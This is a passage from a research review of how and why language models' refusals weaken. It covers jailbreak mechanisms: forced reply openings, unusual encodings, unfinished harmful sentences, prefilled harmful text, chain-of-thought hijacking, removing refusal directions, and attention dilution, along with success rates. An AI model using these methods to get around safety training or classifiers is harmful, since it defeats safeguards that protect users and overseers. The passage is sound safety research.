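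The direction of the overall effect depended on how each model responded to having refused something. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but significantly lowered it on five other models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. On Haiku 4.5, for example, compliance was highest with no earlier refusal, lower after a related refusal, and almost zero after an unrelated one.

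In this experiment, the relevant earlier request shared a topic with the final request and was also a larger version of it. Because the model had just refused the larger request, the user seemed to be making a concession. In the original 1975 experiment on people, the technique did not work without this apparent concession. Another experiment could separate the effects of topic and concession by using a refused request that is on the same topic but is not a larger version of the final one.

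Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with its previous refusal. A model that declines to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. This explanation fits the advantage of related refusals, but not the effect of unrelated ones on the Opus models. The models showed no sign of recognising the technique, since none of the 5,400 final replies after a related refusal in the main set mentioned persuasion.

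Part of the effect on Opus 5 also came from conversations in which it had already partly answered the larger request. It fully refused that request in only 57.5% of conversations and often supplied part of the ranking in the others. It then complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. Keeping only the conversations with a full refusal reduced the gain from 36.5 points to 33.7 or 27.0, depending on how the requests are weighted. Partial answers could also exaggerate the advantage of related refusals on Opus 5, because only a partial answer on the same topic can contain the answer to the smaller request. Six of the other models fully refused the larger request at least 86% of the time, so the problem is smaller for them.

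### The missing control and the type of request

Jordan's design has no unrelated harmless question, so it is unclear whether the related harmless question lowered compliance because of its topic or because any earlier exchange would have done so. The unrelated refusal both changes the subject and adds a refusal to the conversation, so the design can't separate those effects either. Sun and colleagues found that agents behaved more safely after completing ordinary tasks, which suggests that an earlier exchange can lower compliance even when it is on a different topic. But they tested different models and requests, and their agents were using software tools.

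The experiment can also show only a limited amount about safety, because its 60 requests ask for hedged opinions, not dangerous instructions. Two AI coders, who saw only the models' refusals of direct requests, agreed that the refusals were about a lack of knowledge for 53 of the 60 requests, as when a model says it would only be guessing. The coders never both identified a moral objection for the same request. A model that gives a tentative opinion after declining to rank a whole industry has not necessarily abandoned a safety rule.

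A smaller experiment used requests from public benchmarks that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, excluding the clearly harmful prompts. It covered 399 model-request pairs, with one attempt in each condition. A related refusal did not significantly raise compliance on any of the six models. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests for that model, even this fall was within the margin of error. The harmless question no longer lowered compliance, so its large effect may be specific to the requests for opinions.

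The advantage of related over unrelated refusals persisted, averaging 9.5 points across the models. It shrank and was no longer significant on any individual model when Jordan counted only conversations in which both judges agreed that the model had refused the first request. The benchmark result therefore supports a general effect of relevance less strongly than the result for the 60 opinions does.

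Jordan attributes the different results partly to the type of content requested. Most benchmark requests are for usable content, such as instructions, code or a message ready to send. In another analysis, a related refusal raised compliance by 20.5 points for opinions and explanations but lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content. However, these comparisons used only one attempt per condition, and a pooled estimate for 39 requests for opinions or explanations was a gain of only 6.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

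### Changing what the request asks for

Rewriting the requests themselves made a much larger difference. Jordan took 265 benchmark requests for usable content, each of which a model had sometimes refused, and used a model to rewrite them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests consistently over four attempts.

Chance cannot account for this. A model that refuses a request half the time will still answer it four times in a row about one time in 16. But Jordan estimated, from the models' refusal rates on the original requests, that about 29 of the 265 would have passed if rewriting had made no difference. Under a stricter rule that treated disagreements between the judges as failures, 257 still passed.

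The rewriting changed the kind of help requested as well as the frame. Suppose someone asks for a letter cancelling a gym membership, and then asks how gym cancellations work. A full answer to the first request is a letter ready to send, while an explanation may be helpful but leaves the person to write the letter. If a model refuses to write the letter and then explains the process, it has given a different kind of help and has not reversed its refusal.

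By contrast, saying that the letter is for a class on consumer rights would change only the request's framing, as long as the person still wanted a finished letter.

The rewriting experiment had no control in which the requests were reworded but still asked for usable content. Klerings and colleagues found that grammatical form alone can change refusal rates considerably, so some of the 263 requests might have succeeded after any careful rewriting. The original requests also came only from the harmless and controversial parts of the benchmarks, so the result does not show how models would respond to requests for explanations of clearly harmful subjects.

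## Why would a model continue its context instead of refusing?

Neither a relevant setting nor added text consistently makes refusals more or less likely, so researchers have also studied how models continue the surrounding text. Context-following is a model's tendency to continue the patterns, tasks and wording already in its prompt. When an answer would continue the prompt more naturally than a refusal, this tendency makes the model more likely to answer, whether or not the request seems to have a legitimate purpose.

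There are at least four versions of this explanation. They are compatible with each other, but each one has trouble with a different kind of result:

| Explanation | Why the model answers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Training to follow instructions and predict text outweighs training to refuse | Prompts that create no such conflict weaken refusals just as much |
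| Contextual entrainment | Words already in the prompt become more probable | The same words have very different effects depending on their role |
| Demonstrations as evidence | Earlier exchanges make it more probable that this assistant answers such requests | The same demonstrations have different effects in a different order |
| Local coherence | An answer fits the unfinished sentence better than a refusal does | Models refuse as promptly in mid-sentence as they do after a full stop |

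### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers the oldest of these explanations. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable.

Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and other models of the time, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when asked directly, seven when the prompt required an opening that a refusal would be unlikely to follow, and two when the required opening was neutral. It answered eight when the prompt restricted the wording of the reply, and none when those restrictions were reversed. The neutral opening and reversed restrictions were controls with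 a similar form, so added text alone cannot explain the differences. But the numbers are small, and the required opening had no effect on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues described another cause of jailbreaks, mismatched generalisation, which involves no conflict between objectives. A model learns to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may never have learned to refuse harmful requests in some of them. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were in an unusual encoding, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. Klerings and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on the grammatical forms in the training data fits this explanation better than it fits competing objectives.

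Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not remove the conflict, because it lies in what the training rewards. For example, the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, penalised the model for moving too far from the original text predictor, so safety training had to trade refusals against ordinary text prediction. Dai and Patel's results for OLMo before and after preference optimisation suggest that the balance can still shift.

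The main weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any result, because any rise in compliance can be attributed to helpfulness and any fall to safety. To make predictions, researchers need to measure the influence of each separately, which Wei and colleagues could not do because they had no access to the models' internals.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, came closer by looking for the attention heads responsible for a jailbreak that works by moving a short piece of text within the prompt. They studied two open models of about 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are the units in each attention layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Deng and colleagues called a head a safety head if switching it off made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a continuation head if switching it off made the jailbreak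 succeed less often.

They then made the heads' output five times stronger. On Llama-2-7B, the jailbreak's success rate on one benchmark fell from 16.0% to 4.4% when they amplified three safety heads, and rose to 64.2% when they amplified three continuation heads instead. The rate moved in the same directions on two other benchmarks.

Deng and colleagues' results are causal evidence that different parts of the model push the reply in opposite directions. They are weaker evidence that one side is a general drive to continue text, because the "continuation" heads were chosen by their effect on the jailbreak, and any head that helps the model produce an answer would qualify. A further test is whether the same heads also help a model continue an unfinished recipe or story. Deng and colleagues limited replies to 32 tokens, so their scores mostly reflect how a reply begins.

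### Contextual entrainment

Contextual entrainment is a language model's tendency to give words a higher probability merely because they appeared earlier in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. For example, putting "Japan is in Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is on makes the model more likely to answer "Asia".

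Earlier text can affect a model's answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. Niu and colleagues put four kinds of text before their questions: a true statement about a similar fact, a true statement about something unrelated, a false statement, and a single random word. Even the random word became more probable as an answer. The probabilities of words from the earlier text typically began between 0.001% and 0.1% and rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

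Meaning still affected the size of the rise, which was larger for false statements than for true ones. Related text could also help. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the main language of Russia, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". Niu and colleagues therefore object to grouping all unhelpful context as "irrelevant". They also say that their term implies no similarity to human psychology, unlike explanations based on relevance theory.

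A large rise in a word's probability may not change the reply. A word that goes from 0.001% to 0.1% becomes a hundred times more probable, but the model will still almost never produce it. Similarly, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99%, entrainment can multiply the probabilities of many other words without causing the model to answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure to whole sentences. They calculate the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens when the sentence is already in the prompt, and subtract the average when it isn't:

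E = (1/n) Σᵢ log π(cᵢ | c, q, c₍<ᵢ₎) − (1/n) Σᵢ log π(cᵢ | q, c₍<ᵢ₎)

Here c is the sentence, n is the number of tokens in it, q is the question that follows it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each token. In both terms, the model has already received the sentence's earlier tokens, c₍<ᵢ₎, as the start of its reply.

Suppose the question is "Which country is Tokyo in?" and the sentence is "Paris is in France". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

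| Token | Probability without the sentence in the prompt | Probability with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| is | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 times |
| in | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 times |
| France | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2 times |

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61 and that of 2 is 0.69, so E = (4.61 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 4 = 1.67. On average, each token becomes about 5.3 times as probable. As a reply, the whole sentence becomes 800 times as probable as it was before, but its probability is still about 6%, and a reply about Tokyo could remain far more likely.

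Liu and Chu tested 26 models. Across three models, each with and without instruction training, E averaged 2.02 for factual sentences, a factor of about 7.5 per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, instruction training barely changed E (2.11 without it and 2.14 with it), but the model lost much less accuracy when a true statement about something else came before the question. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% without the training and from 79.2% to 73.0% with it. Instruction training can therefore reduce the harm from entrainment without reducing entrainment itself.

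It is unclear whether larger models are less affected. Liu and Chu found that entrainment usually fell with size. For example, E for opinion statements fell from 3.91 to 3.35 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, though E for false factual statements rose slightly. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that in two older model families, the largest models resisted false claims four times as well as the smallest but were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. The two studies' results for false statements differ, perhaps because one measured whole sentences and the other single tokens.

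Liu and Chu also found that switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved entrainment on factual sentences, from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. A direct test for jailbreaks would be to switch off these heads and see whether refusals return. All three entrainment studies used harmless questions or opinions and did not measure refusals.

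Some of Dai and Patel's results suggest that entrainment is not enough to explain jailbreaks. Llama often copied a prefix from its demonstrations and still refused, and harmless demonstrations lowered its compliance even though they filled the prompt with the wording of helpful replies. Entrainment could make a model more likely to repeat a harmful passage when polishing it, but it is a poor explanation for the high rate of harmful translations in Chu and colleagues' experiments, because a translation uses different words.

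### Demonstrations as evidence

A prompt full of demonstrations may also affect the model by showing what kind of exchange it is in. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this with Bayesian inference, a mathematical rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. The model starts with low odds of behaving in some unusual way, and each demonstration of that behaviour raises them. For N demonstrations, the log-odds are:

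log-odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

The starting log-odds are b, the strength of the evidence is γ, and α makes each new demonstration count for less than the one before. Suppose that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the log-odds are √N − 4:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, quickly around the switch point of 16 demonstrations, and slowly again near the top. A model could therefore seem unaffected by a few demonstrations and then change its behaviour abruptly, even though the evidence had been building up with each one.

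Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a persona, such as a narcissist. They measured the probability that the model's next answer would match the persona. Their predicted curve matched the results closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data.

This is impressive, but the held-out data came from the same tasks as the data used to fit the formula, so the formula did not have to predict a new kind of behaviour. In some tests, Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona, and the held-out cases differed only in the strength of the push. The formula also describes averages over many questions, and a one-word answer in a persona's voice is very different from a detailed answer to a harmful request.

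The formula, like Zhang and colleagues' model of accumulating evidence, has no term for order, so recency bias is evidence against this simple form of it. Bigelow and colleagues could not have detected recency bias, because all the demonstrations in each prompt showed the same persona.

When demonstrations are mixed, the account must also specify what they are evidence of. A harmless demonstration could be evidence of an assistant that answers everything, or of an ordinary assistant that refuses harmful requests. The account can therefore describe both the amplification and the dilution that Dai and Patel found, but it did not predict which model would show which effect.

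### The same text under different labels

A text's role in a prompt can matter more than its wording. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave models 500 multiple-choice exam questions, each with a statement that a particular wrong option was correct. They changed only the label in front of the statement and counted how often the models chose that wrong option.

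| Model | Correct answers with no statement | Chose the wrong option: no label | Chose it: labelled "Instruction" | Chose it: labelled "Example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

Entrainment alone cannot explain these differences, because the wrong answer appears in the same words in every prompt. The results better fit the idea that models use context to infer what kind of text they have been given. When Zhu and colleagues put a statement labelled "Reference" inside a larger "Example", GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 28.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the "Reference" label alone. The label's effect therefore depended on the text around it.

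The labels' meanings do not fully explain adoption either. On Llama-3-8B, a made-up word used as a label led to the highest adoption (88.4%). Models may adopt a confident statement by default, and "Example" may be unusual in discouraging this.

Part of the 95.6% could be ordinary obedience rather than factual error, because a user who writes an instruction saying that the answer is B may want the model to reply "B". The effect nearly vanished on arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer itself. Labels therefore seem to matter most when a model can reuse the supplied text directly, as when a user asks it to polish or summarise a passage.

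Zhu and colleagues did not study refusals. To connect their result with jailbreaks, researchers could label the same demonstrations either as part of the current conversation or as examples from someone else's. If models treat demonstrations as evidence about the current conversation, labeling them as someone else's should weaken their effect.

### Unfinished sentences

Local coherence works over a much shorter span of text than demonstrations do. Kim and colleagues compared complete harmful questions with versions that broke off partway through a sentence. They used 210 questions and mainly tested open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

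The average attack success rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for incomplete ones. These figures count any reply that the judge model scored above zero for harmfulness, although under its instructions a score up to 0.2 meant no harmful content. When only scores above 0.5 counted, the rates fell to 13.8% and 25.0%, but the gap stayed about the same. In a set of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, human labellers judged 24.8% harmful for complete questions and 47.1% for one type of incomplete question.

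Kim and colleagues use refusal distance to measure how many tokens a model generates before it begins to refuse. They assume that these tokens are harmful. If a model refuses at once, the distance is 0, and if it first completes the sentence with 12 more tokens, the distance is 12. The measure does not show how harmful the tokens are, since they could contain a dangerous detail or something vague that anyone could have guessed.

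Refusal distances were longer for incomplete prompts than for complete ones, and most refusals came after the end of a sentence. Telling the models not to end the sentence increased the distance further. Local coherence predicts these results, because a refusal sounds out of place until the sentence is over.

However, leaving a sentence unfinished did not always weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues tried nine types of continuation. The most effective led into a method or a sequence of steps, where the natural next words are the harmful content. Those that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction had lower attack success rates than complete questions. Since all nine types left the sentence unfinished, the kind of text that would naturally come next must also matter. The effect of hypothetical wording also varies, since Klerings and colleagues found that complete requests in the conditional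 form were the most successful.

The effect also depends on the markers that separate chat turns. Kim and colleagues' main results seem to come from prompts without these markers. On Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the question unfinished raised the attack success rate from 32.9% to 57.9% without the markers but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with them. Marking the end of the user's turn may have given the model a natural place to start refusing. But on Qwen3-4B the increase was larger with the markers (from 42.4% to 65.5%) than without them (from 24.3% to 32.6%), so this explanation does not hold for every model.

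Newer models did better on both complete and incomplete questions. GPT-4o's replies to incomplete questions also had lower average harmfulness scores than GPT-3.5 Turbo's for every type of continuation. This could mean that newer models can interrupt a sentence more easily, or that they refuse harmful requests more reliably in general. The improvement on complete questions favours the second explanation.

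Kim and colleagues then tried to fix this by finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts, each paired with an immediate refusal. The training covered three types of continuation but clearly helped with only one. Most of the types it had not covered became more effective at producing harmful replies. The model improved more on complete questions than on incomplete ones, although the training contained only incomplete ones. Similar training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner but raised the attack success rate and lowered the quality of its text.

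Kim and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the finetuned Llama learned to react to a distinctive phrase rather than learning the general rule that it may stop mid-sentence. This resembles Kim and Kim's finding that training on stock refusals can tie refusing to surface features of a request.

Changing the activity of selected neurons, the individual units in the network, gave more control. Kim and colleagues found "termination neurons" that became more active around the ends of sentences. Doubling this activity produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful replies. Quadrupling it produced fewer refusals and more unrelated text, so the multiplier has to be fairly precise.

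They also looked for "continuation neurons" by comparing a model's activity under two instructions, one to keep writing without end and one to stop if the request was harmful. Amplifying these neurons made harmful replies more common. It also made the model answer more harmless requests that it would otherwise have refused, so the neurons seem to suppress refusals in general, not just keep the text going. This may be because only one of the two instructions used to identify them mentioned harm.

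### The first tokens of the reply

All four explanations concern how the text already in the context influences what the model writes next. Once a reply begins, its first words become part of that context, and safety training has most of its effect on those words.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, which had learned only to continue text. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

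D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log (P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next token w, and Q(w) is the probability that the base model gives it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If the two models' probabilities are the same, the divergence is 0.

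Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions. The models' next-token predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less afterwards, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

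The opening words of a reply can also lead a model to refuse. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its replies with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those openings more probable.

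Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would take this shortcut. Supervised finetuning pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so most of the learning happens at the start of a refusal. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a later word has a probability of 0.98 because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.02.

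Lyu and colleagues assume that later tokens become almost certain, but in the models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. The push on later tokens would then be weaker than at the start but far from zero. This makes shallow training more likely but not unavoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows this by changing the order of the training examples, which made the suppression of unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strong between positions 20 and 100 of a reply.

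Lyu and colleagues also found that when they inserted a short harmful passage into a partly written refusal, models often continued the passage, even after a long stretch of refusing. Depth is therefore only part of the problem, because a model may follow whichever text came last. People who run open models can edit a reply in this way, but most users of chat products cannot.

A model that continues a harmful reply may still have detected the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harm became easier to read as the reply grew longer, although they were clear mainly at marker tokens that researchers inserted into the reply.

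In most jailbreaks, the prompt can influence the first tokens of the reply only by changing their probabilities. This may be enough if safety training has left the rest of the reply mostly unchanged. An instruction, a set of demonstrations or an unfinished sentence then only needs to get the model to begin an answer, and the model's tendency to stay consistent can lead it to continue.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* how small that initial difference can be. They gave the base version of Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, and supplied different openings for its replies. Two of the openings used the same ordinary word and differed only in punctuation and spacing. Replies to the unsafe requests were harmful 0.2% of the time with one of these openings and 42.4% of the time with the other.

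Wang and colleagues think that each opening leads to the kind of text it usually came before in the training data, which would explain a gap that the openings' meanings do not. They tested the idea on mathematics by retraining the model on data in which "chicken" replaced every instance of a word that often began worked solutions. Starting a reply with "chicken" then led the model to reason carefully and raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

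The safety result is hard to explain by competing objectives, at least if that means a clash between separate stages of training. The base model had not been through the later stages that teach chat models to refuse, yet it almost never gave a harmful reply after one of the two openings. Shallow changes also occur outside safety training. When Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, the models' predictions again differed most at the first two tokens.

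The size of the gap may not carry over to chat models, whose safety training makes some openings much less probable. The edits to the training data also involved mathematics, so the idea that similar associations caused the gap in harmful replies is an inference. Researchers could test it by changing which openings come before refusals in the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether it refuses after the new openings.

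## What changes inside the model when refusal weakens?

A prompt can weaken a refusal only by changing the activity inside the model that produces the reply. Researchers can record this activity and look for patterns that correlate with refusals. They can also intervene by editing the activity and checking whether the reply changes. An intervention can show that a particular edit is enough to weaken refusals, but jailbreak prompts may work differently. Nearly all of this research uses open models of modest size, because outsiders can't read or edit the activity of closed ones.

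### The refusal direction

At each token and each layer of the network, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers. A refusal direction is a difference-in-means vector, calculated from harmful and harmless prompts and scaled to a length of 1:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is the average list for each set of prompts. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this single direction controlled refusals in the chat models they studied. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

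Adding the direction means adding a multiple of r to the model's activity. Removing it means subtracting however much of r the activity x contains:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Suppose the activity is just two numbers, x = (10, 5), and r = (0.6, 0.8). The activity contains 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 units of r. Removing them subtracts 10 × r = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3), which contains none of r.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran both interventions on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. Removing the direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They used the layer and token position where removal weakened refusals most, so these figures show the effect at its strongest.

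Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions could each control refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds had similar directions, while refusals of unclear or impossible requests had rather different ones. Yet steering a model along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

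*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) looked for a single direction that separated refused prompts from answered ones in small Qwen models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no direction scored above 0.73, while a probe that used all of the activity reached about 0.85. So although a refusal direction is a convenient way to control a model, it may capture only part of what the model computes when it refuses. It can also stop working when the prompt changes, as it did in the steering experiments with neutral instructions.

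### A separate signal for harm

The prompts used to compute a refusal direction are both harmful and likely to be refused, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Researchers recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The models seem to represent harm at the first position and the coming refusal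 at the second, a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

These are correlations, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues also steered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they asked the models whether a request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm. The models normally answered "No" and mostly still did when the refusal direction was added, but they answered "Certainly" when the harm direction was added.

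The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects a model's judgement of harm. The second is weaker evidence, because a refusal direction might also promote words like "No". In Zhao, Huang and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction changes the answer for a plainly harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". This probably didn't make the model classify the request as safe. A simpler explanation is that the direction makes negative words more likely whatever the question. Zhao, Huang and colleagues accepted a similar point in an online discussion of the paper, where they said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what steering does, and that the direction may work by directly producing the words of a refusal.

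Harm signals also appear in models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models from four families. Some were base models, and others had had their refusals deliberately removed. On average, a randomly chosen harmful prompt would rank above a harmless one about 98% of the time (a score of 0.982). This is a correlation, but it suggests that models learn to represent harm from ordinary text, before any safety training.

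Probe scores can make harm detection look more general than it is. Kwon's probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on one benchmark, where it gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.97 out of 1. On unsafe prompts with different wording, the average fell to 0.49. A probe may therefore be partly detecting the style of its training examples.

Strengthening a harm signal doesn't always produce refusals. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculated directions in the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 11 kinds of harm, and removed what each had in common with a general harm direction. They then added the remainder to the models' activations on harmless prompts. In Qwen, adding the hate and harassment signal raised the share of prompts the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage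 points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the prompts. Adding the illegal activity signal raised the share classified as harmful by only 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1% of the prompts.

That contrast is not typical. Within each model, the signals that raised harm judgements most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Harm judgement and refusal are therefore separate but usually connected, and a jailbreak could work by weakening either one or the connection between them.

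### How added text can dilute attention

The harm signal can weaken when less information from the harmful words reaches the reply. An attention head gives every earlier token a positive weight, then divides each weight by the total so that the shares add up to 100%. Adding other text can therefore reduce the share that goes to the harmful words, an effect called attention dilution.

Suppose the harmful words in a prompt have a total weight of 200. If the rest of the prompt also has a weight of 200, the harmful words get 200 / 400, or half of the attention. If the rest has a weight of 2,000, the same harmful words still have a weight of 200 but get only 200 / 2,200, or about 9% of the attention.

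Added text draws attention away from the harmful words in proportion to its total weight, which depends on its content as well as its length. Suppose the harmful words have a total weight of 200. Adding 2,000 tokens with a weight of 1 each cuts their share of the attention to 9%, but if the added tokens have a weight of 0.1 each, the harmful words keep half. Text related to the request could therefore dilute attention more than unrelated text of the same length, if the attention heads give it more weight. This is a version of Shah and colleagues' explanation for their results with related passages.

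The calculation describes a single attention head, but a model has hundreds, and some may keep most of their attention on the harmful words. A smaller share of attention may also be enough for the model to detect harm.

### Attention during jailbreaks

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the share of attention on a harmful request surrounded by other text, then divided it by the share when the request was alone. They tracked this ratio in Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B while an automated attack repeatedly revised 60 tokens of added text. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 over the attack. The other three models showed the same pattern.

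Since the added text was always 60 tokens long, length can't explain the fall. The final text must have drawn more weight than the original text, or lowered the weight of the request. For two other types of attack, Hu and colleagues replaced part of the added text with placeholders. The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

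However, the attack selects text because it produces harmful answers, and the text changes much more than attention, so lower attention to the request could be a side effect. When Hu and colleagues made the model's attention more concentrated, attacks succeeded less often. They suggest that the model may have either focused on the harmful request and refused, or focused on the added text and missed the request. The intervention therefore doesn't show that restoring attention to the request restores refusals.

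The jailbreak in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* makes a reasoning model think at length about a harmless puzzle before it answers a harmful request. To see what the extra reasoning changes, Zhao, Fu and colleagues calculated an attention ratio for each head of Qwen3-14B:

attention ratio = Σₜ∈H αₜ / Σₜ∈P αₜ

Here αₜ is the attention that token t receives, H is the set of tokens in the harmful request, and P is the set of tokens in the puzzle. The ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, mainly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

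The falling ratio means that attention moved from the request towards the puzzle, perhaps because the model was still working on the puzzle. Simple dilution, as in the toy calculation, would not lower the ratio, because the ratio compares two parts of the prompt and leaves out the reasoning. If the request and the puzzle each had a weight of 200 and the reasoning added 2,000, each one's share of attention would fall from 50% to about 8%, but their ratio would still be 1.

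Zhao, Fu and colleagues also measured the strength of the refusal direction in the model's activity at the final input token. This strength fell for harmful requests as they increased the reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but hardly changed for harmless ones. The pattern was similar on GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment controlled the length of the reasoning, but the link between attention and the refusal signal is still a correlation.

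Switching off six of the heads whose attention ratio fell most with longer reasoning weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads, so the selected heads help produce that signal. This doesn't show that jailbreaks work because these heads lose attention, and the experiment measured an internal signal rather than the number of refusals.

Longer reasoning doesn't affect every model the same way. s1-32B, an open reasoning model, complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests with minimal reasoning, 51% with its usual amount and 80% when the prompt encouraged more. On GPT-5-mini, the jailbreak succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high.

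### Length and dilution in safety classifiers

The clearest attempt to separate dilution from length concerns safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, and not chat models that refuse. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed an unsafe passage in harmless encyclopedia text and increased the total from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage. The table gives the average share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught:

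| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
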